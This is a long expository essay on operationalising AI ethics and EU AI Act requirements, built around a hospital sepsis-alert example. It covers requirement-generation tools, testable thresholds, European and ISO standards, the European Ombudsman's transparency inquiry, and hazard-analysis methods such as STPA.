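The question about character could be very useful to the hospital. A discussion of what the alerts might do to nurses over several years could easily turn to vigilance, and then to the habit of taking readings. None of the usual AI principles leads to that topic so directly. The right question is easy to find in hindsight, though, and the nurses might just as well have predicted that the alerts would make them more careful.

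The answers are grouped around core values, such as privacy. Much like the values hierarchy, each group contains the particular forms of the value that people mentioned, such as not having their recordings sold. People usually mention only some of the relevant points, so the team completes each group from the law and the philosophical literature. Managers and representatives of the people affected then rank the groups. They consider, among other things, whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether it respects existing ethical guidelines. In the fashion shop, this step might move privacy back above helpfulness, or at least high enough to comply with the law. Published lists therefore enter the process only after people have had a chance to think for themselves.

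The team next writes "ethical value requirements", which can concern the technology or the organisation. In one of Spiekermann and Winkler's examples, users must be able to consent easily to the use of their data, with information they can reach instantly and laypeople can understand. The standard encourages teams to add measurable thresholds. The team then asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and designs a control against each threat. Where the stakes are high, it also estimates each threat's likelihood and damage, and records the residual risk. A numbered register links every control to the value it serves.

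In the hospital, vigilance might lead to a requirement that every patient gets a full set of readings at least every four hours, whether or not the software has sent an alert. One threat is that a busy nurse treats a silent phone as a reason to skip a patient. As a control, the software could send a message when readings are overdue, so that nurses don't mistake missing readings for a stable patient. Some controls do not involve technology. The shop, for instance, needs enough staff to answer the calls, or its app would be of little help.

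### How much more this process finds

Spiekermann and Winkler report that participants in three earlier case studies identified an average of 16 to 19 values each. For one telemedicine company, students found 54 ways its platform might harm values and 63 ways it might support them. These numbers are large, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison.

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared the three ethical questions with ordinary product planning. In the study, 71 students on a master's course in information systems worked on an app for bicycle couriers, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, they drew up a product roadmap, a plan of future features that takes account of technical trends, competitors and users' presumed needs. After six more hours of teaching, on the three theories, they analysed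 the same product again, once with each theory. Each idea counted only the first time it came up, so any overlap was credited to the roadmap. The ethical analyses still produced more than three times as many ideas connected with values as the roadmap did.

The comparison favours the ethical questions in other ways. The students answered them after they had already thought about the product, and they considered it three times instead of once. They were told to look for harms, benefits and virtues, and the researchers counted ideas about values, which a roadmap is not designed to produce. A useful comparison would be another group given three sessions on a plain question such as "what could go wrong?". The number of ideas also does not show that they included the important ones, and the researchers did not follow the products into use to see which harms occurred. Still, the experiment makes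 it fairly clear that people who plan only features leave out many concerns they are capable of thinking of.

The process is expensive and works best early. At the telemedicine company, managers had already settled the purpose of the business and were reluctant to change it. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the approach would change 80 to 85 percent of how one designs a system, but also said they would "definitely use it again". A hospital that buys finished software cannot make changes on that scale, but it could still set requirements for its own staff and rotas, and ask the vendor for a few changes before signing.

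### Generating requirements from documentation

A team with no lawyer and no time for months of interviews may want software to write the first draft. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) evaluated an open-source tool for this called TERE4AI. To build it, they used a script to split the AI Act into its articles, paragraphs and points. A large language model then extracted the individual duties, permissions and exemptions, which they call norms, and a second model from a different family checked the results.

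When a user submits a system, the tool reads its documentation but not its code. It looks for 44 facts, such as the system's field and how autonomously it acts, and keeps only those it can support with a quotation from the text. The user can correct these facts. Fixed rules then determine how the Act classifies the system, and the language model drafts requirements for each article that applies, citing the norms behind each requirement.

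Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tried the tool on two public projects in November 2026. One ranks job applicants from their CVs, and the other identifies organs and tissues in medical scans and predicts body statistics. The tool drafted 126 requirements for the first and 124 for the second. It had very little information to work from. It read three files for one project and two for the other, and left 38 and 39 of the 44 facts blank.

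Five specialists in AI ethics rated a sample of 37 requirements, all from the articles on what a high-risk system itself must do. They scored each requirement from 1 to 5 on three qualities and answered yes or no on whether it was specific to the system.

| Quality | Requirements that most experts rated highly (of 37) | Agreement among experts (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 | −0.13 |
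| Complete | 37 | −0.12 |
| Clear | 35 | 0.16 |
| Specific to the system | 36 | 0.15 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The values are very low despite the high marks because nearly every mark was a 4 or a 5, which left almost no differences between requirements for the experts to agree about. Each expert liked the output, but we cannot tell from their marks which requirements were better than others.

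Six requirements were not specific to the system, according to at least one expert, and all six came from norms that are optional or apply only under some condition. In two of them, one expert objected that the word "must" created a duty that the Act does not contain. The two requirements that most experts found unclear were the longest in the sample, at 297 and 353 words, and one expert suggested splitting such requirements into verifiable parts. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the hiring tool named program files that no expert had opened. Three experts accepted TERE4AI's classification of the medical tool as high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited the tool, and one could not tell.

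A language model also rated the sample, and agreed with the majority of the experts on correctness and completeness in all 37 cases. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues point out that a model that approved everything would have done just as well. The test contained almost no bad requirements, so it is weak evidence that a second model could replace the experts.

For a team worried about omissions, the study's greatest weakness is that nobody rated what was missing. The experts judged each requirement against the norms it cited, so scores did not drop when the tool overlooked a norm or a fact about the system. The experts were not lawyers, and the study did not compare the tool with a person or a simpler program. The study shows that the tool can write plausible requirements that stay close to the wording of the Act, but not how many requirements it leaves out.

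### How organisations check such requirements now

Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 professionals about checking requirements from the AI Act. Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act important, but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six reviewed compliance with checklists, tables or wikis, and six used AI under controlled conditions. None had automated the collection of evidence. Almost half spent less than ten hours a month on the work, and one respondent said the main difficulty was finding the capacity for it alongside daily deadlines.

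Most participants were keen on help from AI. Eighty percent would let it draft and structure requirements, but only 40 percent would let it match legal duties to a project's requirements. They generally wanted human approval of the results and an error rate of no more than 10 percent. The TERE4AI evaluation cannot show whether a tool meets that limit, because an error rate would have to include the requirements the tool failed to write. The sample was small and probably more interested in AI tools than most organisations are, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

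### Choosing and combining the routes

For the sepsis alert, the three approaches would probably produce different items and leave different gaps.

| Approach | An item it might produce | What it might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting from documents | The software tells the nurse when it stops receiving readings | The laboratory's weekend delays, which nobody has written about |
| Asking the people affected | Every patient gets a full set of readings every four hours, even if no alert arrives | Legal duties that nobody on the ward has heard of |
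| Generating from documentation | The instructions for use state how often the software misses sepsis | Anything that is in neither the Act nor the vendor's manual |

A collected list takes a lot of work to compile but little to reuse, and it includes rare concerns that a small team would not think of. It can also prompt a search for omissions, as similar lists do in driving safety. Of these methods, only interviews and visits can reveal a fact known just to the weekend technician, provided that somebody invites the technician, but every project has to repeat them. A generated list takes little work to produce and shows which passage of the law each item is based on, but a person with legal knowledge has to check it, and checking 126 requirements takes considerable work.

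The hospital does not have to pick one. The story of the fashion shop gives some reason to visit the wards before reading anybody's list. The team could then check a collected list for anything the nurses and technicians had not mentioned, and finally check the law for any duties still missing. If the team read the lists first, it might spend its time on the wards confirming them.

### Whether lists become box-ticking

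Many people suspect that a list encourages staff to fill in forms instead of thinking, and the wording of some items gives them good reason. One question in the Pentagon's toolkit is "Have risk assessments that examine the full scope of possible risks been conducted?" A team with a deadline will probably answer yes, though no team could do so honestly, because nobody knows the full scope of possible risks.

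In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) rated all 113 articles of the AI Act for relevance to teams that release software in short cycles, and condensed the most relevant into 12 items. Eleven practitioners then assessed the items. They readily accepted regular human review of AI output, which good teams do already, but were much less sure about documenting the influence of AI on each piece of work. That item drew the survey's only "strongly disagree", for feasibility, and the objection was to the effort, not the aim. One participant thought the items were realistic only if they became part of daily work and did not feel like an extra burden. Schrader and colleagues also cite an earlier study of three German organisations, in which staff bypassed new AI policies to keep up their pace.

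This only partly supports the suspicion. Bypassing a policy is not quite the same as ticking boxes without thinking, although time pressure could explain both. The 11 practitioners gave opinions about a list without having spent a year working with it. Neither study compares the systems that teams build with and without a list, a comparison that would settle the matter.

The argument for lists is that people forget things. Even specialists rarely brought up surrender, so a team relying on its own thinking could easily have missed it. A list can also leave room for judgement. In Stumborg and colleagues' scheme, "no" is an acceptable answer, and somebody must then reduce the risk or accept it. Because a "no" does not stop the project, people have less reason to answer falsely. This will not help if the person accepting the risk never reads the answers, or if a manager treats every "no" as a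 failure.

The wording of an item can make thoughtless answers harder. A ward manager can tick "dismissed alerts reviewed" without opening the log. If the item is "Which dismissed alert this week worried you most, and why?", the manager has to look at some alerts or invent one.

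## Making requirements testable, and where standards bodies stop

A question such as "Which dismissed alert this week worried you most?" makes a manager think, but it has no failing answer. The hospital also needs requirements that could stop it from buying the software. "The software must detect sepsis reliably" is too vague for this, because the vendor and the hospital could look at the same results and disagree about whether they were good enough.

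### Measure, threshold, population and judge

A testable item has four parts. The measure is what someone counts, and the acceptance threshold is its pass mark. The test population is the set of patients, staff or situations in which the counting takes place. The judge is a named person who decides doubtful cases and signs the result. For the sepsis alert, the hospital might write this:

| Part | Wording |
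|---|---|
| Measure | Of the adult inpatients who develop sepsis, the share for whom the software sends an alert before a doctor has diagnosed it |
| Threshold | At least 80% |
| Test population | Every adult inpatient of this hospital in the past twelve months, including nights and weekends |
| Judge | Two intensive-care doctors decide who had sepsis, without seeing the alerts, and the medical director signs the result |

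Without these details, useless software could pass. If alerts sent after a diagnosis counted, software that warned nurses about patients already on antibiotics would score well. If the vendor chose the patients, it could pick them from a hospital where laboratory results always arrive on time. Doctors who have seen the alerts may be more likely to diagnose sepsis in the patients who triggered them, which would inflate the software's score.

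The measure also needs a definition of what counts as one case. The software scores each patient 96 times a day. Suppose the vendor says it is right about 85% of patients without sepsis. This could mean that 85% of them never trigger an alert during their stay, which nurses can probably cope with. It could also mean that 85% of their scores stay below the alert level, in which case each of these patients would trigger about 14 false alerts a day.

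Items about staff need the same four parts. The team earlier considered requiring a full set of readings for every patient at least every four hours. It might set the threshold at 95% of patients across the whole hospital. But if nine wards of equal size reach 98% and the tenth reaches 68%, the hospital still meets the threshold with an average of 95%, and the tenth ward may be the one where nurses have stopped measuring because their phones are silent. It would be better to apply the threshold to each ward and to choose a judge who does not manage the ward.

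### The same alert on two wards

The alert's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger it, and its specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not. Suppose the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity 85%, counted once per patient. On a medical ward, 7% of patients have sepsis, compared with 2% on a surgical ward.

| For every 1,000 patients | Medical ward (7%) | Surgical ward (2%) |
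|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 56 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 14 | 4 |
| False alerts | 140 | 147 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 29% | 10% |

The general formula, with *p* for the share of patients who have sepsis, is:

share of correct alerts = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

False alerts come from patients without sepsis, who make up nearly everyone on both wards, so the number of false alerts hardly changes. The number of correct alerts falls in proportion to the number of sick patients. If an examination takes ten minutes, nurses spend about 35 minutes examining patients for each case the software finds on the medical ward, and an hour and 42 minutes on the surgical ward.

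If the hospital's list requires at least one alert in four to be correct, the same software passes on wards where at least 5.9% of patients have sepsis and fails on all others. For 29% of its alerts on the surgical ward to be correct, it would have to cut false alerts from 15% to about 4% of patients without sepsis, while still catching 80% of cases.

The hospital could set thresholds for sensitivity and specificity instead. The software would then pass on both wards, but the list would not show that surgical nurses have to examine ten patients to find one with sepsis. After a few weeks, they might well stop hurrying to respond to alerts. It would make sense to include both kinds of threshold and to set the required share of correct alerts ward by ward.

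Patients who trigger no alert are also more likely to have sepsis on the medical ward than on the surgical ward. On the medical ward, 14 of roughly 804 such patients have it, or about one in 57, compared with about one in 209 on the surgical ward. Nurses who are reassured by a silent phone therefore take a larger risk on the medical ward, even though its alerts are more trustworthy.

All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards, which they may not be. For example, surgery changes a patient's temperature and pulse, and late blood results affect some wards more than others. A vendor's figures from another hospital can therefore justify running a test but cannot replace it.

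### What the number decides

The vendor could reduce false alerts by raising the cut-off, the score at which the software sends an alert. (The cut-off is a software setting, not an acceptance threshold.) Suppose a higher cut-off lowers sensitivity to 65% and raises specificity to 95%. For every 1,000 patients on the surgical ward, the software would then send 62 alerts instead of 163, and 21% of them would be correct instead of 10%. But it would miss seven patients with sepsis instead of four.

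No calculation can show whether 101 fewer alerts are worth three more missed patients. That depends partly on facts, such as what nurses would do with the time saved and whether they would find the three patients anyway, and partly on how much risk the hospital may impose on a few patients to benefit the rest. Whoever sets the threshold settles part of what the principle of human oversight was meant to protect, even though the threshold looks like a technical detail. A hospital reluctant to make this choice alone might hope to find the figure in a standard.

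### The European standards and their deadlines

In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and extended the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed.

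In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The European Commission later said that the main problems concerned the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. They asked for a small group of experts already involved to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026.

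Legislators then postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems in a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the missing standards as one reason. The rules now apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. If the sepsis software counts as a medical device, the later date probably applies.

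The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A week later, the European Parliament's researchers described the other standards as still under development.

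| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, open to comments from national standards bodies since 7 May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft, with German comments closed on 7 October 2026 |

"EN" marks a European standard and "prEN" a draft of one. The forecast date for the risk management standard is already later than the target of the previous October. That date would leave providers about eight months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the Commission would have to review and cite the standard within that time. The risk management draft also refers to the oversight draft for some of its requirements, so a delay to one may hold up the other.

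### What EN 18286 requires

A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to make sure its products meet their requirements. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the new standard as a clearer way to show compliance with the Act, especially Article 17.

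CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national bodies commented on before publication, says that quality "can be understood as compliance" with the Act's requirements for providers. A provider must work out which legal requirements apply to it, write a strategy for complying with them, and assign responsibilities to people with the necessary competence. Other clauses cover design, testing, data, suppliers and changes to the system, as well as monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents, and what to do when something does not conform. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights.

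An auditor could use the standard to ask the sepsis vendor how it tests a new version, who approves the release, and whether the records show that staff followed the procedure. These questions matter because a vendor with no procedure for changes might alter the cut-off in an update without telling the hospital. But the standard applies to every sector, so it sets no limit on how many sepsis cases the software may miss. A vendor could follow an excellent testing procedure with a very low pass mark.

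The legal benefit is also limited. According to the European Commission's revised request, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet only the requirements that standard covers. Human oversight falls under Article 14, and the standard for it is still a draft. A vendor that advertises compliance with EN 18286 is therefore telling the hospital about the company's management, and hardly anything about whether a nurse can overrule the alert at night.

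### Acceptable risk without a figure

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, comes closer to the hospital's question. A provider identifies the ways its system could cause harm, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimates how probable and severe each harm is. It then decides which risks are acceptable, reduces the rest, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, first for each risk and then overall.

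The provider needs criteria to make these decisions. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires the provider to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management must have a policy for setting the criteria, and there must be a process for updating them. One annex covers the evidence behind them. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and notes that it is useful for a provider to consult other people when defining its criteria.

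One vendor could allow its software to miss up to 20% of sepsis cases, and another could allow 40%. Both might follow the standard if they documented their reasons and evidence. An auditor who thought 40% was too many could appeal to society's values, but society has no stated view on how many sepsis cases software may miss.

The criteria must also cover fundamental rights, because the draft counts interference with a right as harm even if the person suffers no material loss and never learns of it. If the software missed sepsis more often in patients from one ethnic group than in others, the vendor would need a criterion for how large a difference it will accept. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. An annex discusses how to set criteria for such interference. But the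 vendor still has to decide whether a gap of, say, two percentage points is acceptable, which courts and parliaments would normally expect to decide.

A standard that lets providers choose their own level of acceptable risk may not pass the European Commission's review. The Commission's checklist requires a harmonised standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests to be reproducible, so that people can verify compliance objectively. It is debatable whether a choice is arbitrary if the provider has to justify it with evidence, and the Commission will have to decide before it cites the standard. The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product and not the competence or resources of the company. The Commission has now cited EN 18286, although the draft had clauses on both competence and resources, so it evidently does not apply every criterion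 rigidly. Article 17 is about how companies organise themselves, and it would be hard to write a standard for it without such clauses.

### Choosing controls under ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and a company can have an outside body certify that it meets them. The standard leaves even more for the company to decide.

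The company first assesses its AI risks and decides how to treat them. It then determines which controls it needs. Controls are measures that keep risks in check, such as a procedure for reporting concerns or a record of where training data came from. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company compares its choice with this list to check that it has not overlooked anything necessary. It may leave out controls from the list and add its own. Finally, it writes a "statement of applicability", which names the chosen controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding controls.

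Stumborg and colleagues proposed something similar for their 565 questions, with a programme manager discarding any that do not apply. Having to give reasons is a safeguard, because a reviewer can read them and object. A vendor that excluded the control on informing users about incidents, for example, would have to explain why. But two certified companies can have different controls, and a certificate on a vendor's website does not show which ones the vendor left out, so the hospital should also ask for the statement of applicability.

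The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the standard for Article 17. It found fundamental differences in what the standard and the Act mean by "risk" and in the purposes of the two management systems. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company manages risks to its own objectives, which may include treating people well. The Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, whatever the company's objectives are. The risk management draft states that it is not meant for "managing risk faced by organizations". If the sepsis software misses a patient, the vendor may lose a customer and the patient may die. A company could reasonably rank these risks differently from a legislator.

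### Why a general standard leaves the figure out

The two wards are the best argument for this restraint. If a single figure cannot suit two wards in the same hospital, it can hardly suit sepsis alerts, software that ranks job applicants and software that marks exams. EN 18286 and prEN 18228 are horizontal standards, written for all sectors, so a single error rate in them would be too strict for some systems and dangerously lax for others. A fixed figure can also become outdated. A sensitivity of 80% might be very good for a sepsis alert today and poor in three years, but a provider that already met the standard would have little reason to improve.

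Committees can set figures when a product and its use are narrow enough. ISO 15197, a standard for the meters people with diabetes use to test their own blood glucose, requires 95% of readings to be within 15% of a laboratory value, or within 15 milligrams per decilitre when the glucose level is low. These meters all measure the same substance for much the same purpose, and a laboratory can supply the correct value. Setting figures for a sepsis alert is harder because doctors sometimes disagree about whether a patient had sepsis at all, and the right balance between missed cases and false alerts depends on staffing.

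Sector standards do not automatically fill the gap either, although the European drafts leave room for them. The draft of EN 18286 recommends that makers of medical devices build its requirements into their existing quality system under ISO 13485, the sector's own standard. Under prEN 18228, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems. But ISO 14971, the main standard on risk management for medical devices, also requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the levels, and prEN 18228 largely follows its approach. Manufacturers, inspectors and hospitals have therefore worked without a general figure for many years, although they have much more shared experience of infusion pumps than of software that predicts sepsis.

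A general standard need not leave everything about a threshold to the provider, even though the argument for restraint shows that it cannot fix the value. A committee that knows nothing about sepsis could still require providers to publish their criteria, describe the population in which they tested the system, and calculate the share of correct alerts for several populations. The hospital could then see that the surgical ward was likely to have a problem. Such rules would suit hiring software equally well, since the share of suitable applicants also varies between employers.

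### Providers who set their own bar

The objection to the present arrangement is that the company that sets the threshold benefits from a low one. The sepsis vendor knows, or can easily find out, how its software performs before it writes its criteria. It also has to sell to many hospitals, so it benefits from criteria that its product meets at all of them. It can set a low threshold without acting in bad faith, because there will usually be a respectable argument for whichever threshold its product can meet.

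Requirements for evidence and consultation make this harder, as does an auditor who reads the file. A large buyer can also refuse a vendor's criteria and insist on its own. But small hospitals have less bargaining power, and the patients who bear the risk never see the criteria. Neither do job applicants ranked by a program, who usually have no say in which one the employer buys.

Critics also object that the people who write the standards should not be deciding questions of rights. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a similar point when she opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, says that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about how people design and use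 high-risk systems. The consumer organisation BEUC argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the EU should check proposed product laws to ensure they do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that putting fundamental rights into a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards.

These two objections conflict. If the committees set levels of acceptable risk, companies would have less freedom, but the committees would decide more questions of rights. If they don't, providers decide those questions, and their discussions are even less open to the public. A critic who holds both views needs someone else to set the levels. Legislators could do so for the most serious risks, and sector regulators for products they know well. The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards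 are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

### Who sits on the committee

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The complaint concerned Joint Technical Committee 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards. The group said that a few large companies dominated the committee, and it wanted the EU to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes of meetings. It argued that the public should be able to see how harmonised standards are made because the EU's Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law.

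The European Commission answered by citing a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the membership. It added that an association of small businesses leads the working group for standards on risk and quality management, and that the EU pays consumer groups and trade unions to take part. It also defended industry's role, saying that the work requires technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

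The survey is weaker evidence than it seems. Its results are on an internal platform that the public cannot open, and the Commission says it has no official statistics and that the membership list does not show whom members work for. "Independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, which is what the complainant wanted them to disclose. A head count also does not show who has time to draft text and attend every meeting. But the complainant cannot prove that large companies dominate the committee either, because the same information is missing. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

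The Commission gave two reasons for opposing the changes. First, if the committee adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, people who work for AI providers could not take part, and their expertise would be lost. This is a fair objection to those rules, but publishing a list of employers would not exclude anyone. Second, disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money by selling standards. That may justify keeping draft text confidential, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping affiliations secret, because disclosing them would not give away the text that CEN and CENELEC sell.

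The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until the EU cites it, and it pointed to other safeguards: anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, the Commission reviews the final text, and the European Parliament and member states can formally object once it has been cited. But the committee has already made most of the choices by the time these safeguards apply. Someone who comments on a finished draft can see what it requires, but not which alternatives the experts rejected or who opposed them. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted that the Court had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

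Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In Anjinho's view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But Anjinho also made a series of non-binding suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. This request was the headline of the announcement two days later, European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

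Greater openness would make it easier to see whose interests shaped the standards, and might discourage companies from sending experts under other labels. It would not give the hospital a figure for its sepsis alert, because the committee has chosen not to set one. The vendor's risk management file will contain its criteria for acceptable risk, and the hospital can make access to that file a condition of the purchase. The hospital can also write into the contract its own threshold for each ward and the names of the two doctors who will decide which patients had sepsis.

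## Searching for consequences the list omits

The hospital can now write a threshold for each ward into its contract, but only for problems somebody has thought of. In Europe, the vendor will also have a legal duty to look for others. The EU AI Act's *Article 9 Risk Management System* requires providers of high-risk systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also evaluate risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and keep doing both throughout the system's life.

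The duty covers a risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen only once monitoring data from real use point to it. Effects that do not threaten health, safety or rights are excluded, such as a higher laboratory bill because doctors order more blood tests. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This last limit may exclude less than it seems to. The vendor cannot stop a hospital from cutting its night staff, for example, but it could state in the manual how many nurses are needed to respond to the alerts.

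Article 9 does not specify how to search, even though what counts as reasonably foreseeable arguably depends on what an ordinary, competent search would have found.

### Known and unknown scenarios in driving

The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when nothing in a vehicle has broken, but its specification has gaps or its sensors and software are not good enough for a situation. For example, an automatic emergency brake might detect an obstacle where there is none and stop the car in front of a lorry. The sepsis software has the same kind of problem at weekends, when it works as the vendor built it but computes its scores from old blood results.

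As Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain, the standard sorts scenarios into four areas. The same grid works for a hospital:

| | Known to the team | Unknown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A nurse gets an alert and examines the patient within minutes | A phone update changes the alert tone, and nurses still recognise it |
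| Hazardous | Blood results arrive late at weekends | Nurses take fewer readings because their phones are silent |

For known hazardous scenarios, the team changes the system until the risk is acceptable. It looks for unknown ones by varying the conditions of a scenario systematically or at random, by driving on real roads, and by testing a fleet for a long time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) points out that an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one when the team finds it. The team still has to act on that finding to reduce the risk.

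The areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk, so a team could find a hundred rare scenarios and still miss a common one that causes more harm than all of them combined.

ISO 21448 also requires teams to consider whether dangerous conditions tend to occur together. Suppose blood results are late on 10% of the hospital's shifts and 20% of shifts are short of nurses. If the two were unrelated, both would happen on 2% of shifts. But if every shift with late results is also short of nurses, both happen on 10% of shifts, which is five times what a team would estimate by multiplying the two rates.

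Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the standard is based on the assumption that developers can make a specification complete enough before deployment, even though they are expected to experiment and revise along the way. That is a strong assumption for a public road, and perhaps for a hospital ward. The ISO standard also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. If a ward manager told nurses to dismiss every alert immediately to meet a response-time target, the hospital would need another method to find that problem.

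### Prompts and a safety argument

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles from the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, supplies long lists of things to consider, including pitfalls. Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor, described it in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* as a list of all the "Did you think of that?" items. The first edition, from 2020, has 281 pages and includes prompts about lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and developers can skip items that do not matter for their vehicle.

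Such a list, like the Center for Naval Analyses' 565 questions, helps a team that would not have thought of lightning on its own. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), says its lists are not exhaustive and expects teams to add their own items. It covers reasonably foreseeable abuse but omits human drivers' vigilance because it assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle. Adapting these lists would therefore do little to help a hospital anticipate that nurses might gradually stop measuring. Koopman mentions a similar standard for infusion pumps, which may be a better starting point for a hospital.

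The developer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment, with evidence for each step. An independent assessor then checks it, although this person may work for the developer. UL sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark.

For the sepsis alert, the main claim might be that patients on every ward are at least as safe as they were under the old screening round. The argument would have to include the claim that the team has found all the important hazards. Writing this down lets a reviewer challenge it, for instance by asking who spoke to the laboratory. If the team only listed the hazards, the list might look complete.

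### One alert examined in four ways

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives a team a procedure for identifying hazards rather than a ready-made list. The *STPA Handbook* tells a team to name the losses and hazards it wants to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what. For each controller, which can be a person or software, the diagram shows the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. It should also show how each controller must represent the situation in order to act well.

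For each action, the team then asks when it would be unsafe to take it, not to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. An aircraft's automatic brake, for example, is dangerous if it fails to brake on landing, brakes during takeoff, brakes too late after touchdown, or releases before the aircraft has slowed down enough. Each answer must include the circumstances, because they determine whether braking is safe.

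Here is the same analysis for one action of the sepsis software, alerting the nurse:

| Problem | Unsafe alert |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The software sends no alert while a patient is developing sepsis and the latest blood results are ten hours old |
| Given | The software sends an alert about a patient without sepsis while the nurse is treating another patient in danger |
| Mistimed | The software sends an alert two hours after the first signs of sepsis, when the nurse is about to go off duty |
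| Stopped too soon | The phone stops ringing before anyone has examined a patient with sepsis |

The last row applies only if the phone rings until somebody responds, because a single text message has no duration. Each row suggests a requirement. For example, the software could warn the nurse when blood results are older than a set age, or pass an unanswered alert to a colleague.

Someone on the team might want to delete the first row because nurses check their patients anyway. The handbook does not allow this, because an existing safeguard can fail. In the case of the quiet phone, the alert itself weakens the nurses' checks.

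To find that problem, the team has to analyse the nurse as a controller too. The nurse takes readings, and failing to take them while a patient is getting worse is unsafe. The team then asks what could cause this, and one possible cause is that the nurse believes the patient is stable because the phone has been silent. STPA can therefore help a team find the problem before the hospital switches anything on, but only if the diagram includes taking readings. A vendor that drew only its own software and an arrow to the nurse's phone would probably miss it.

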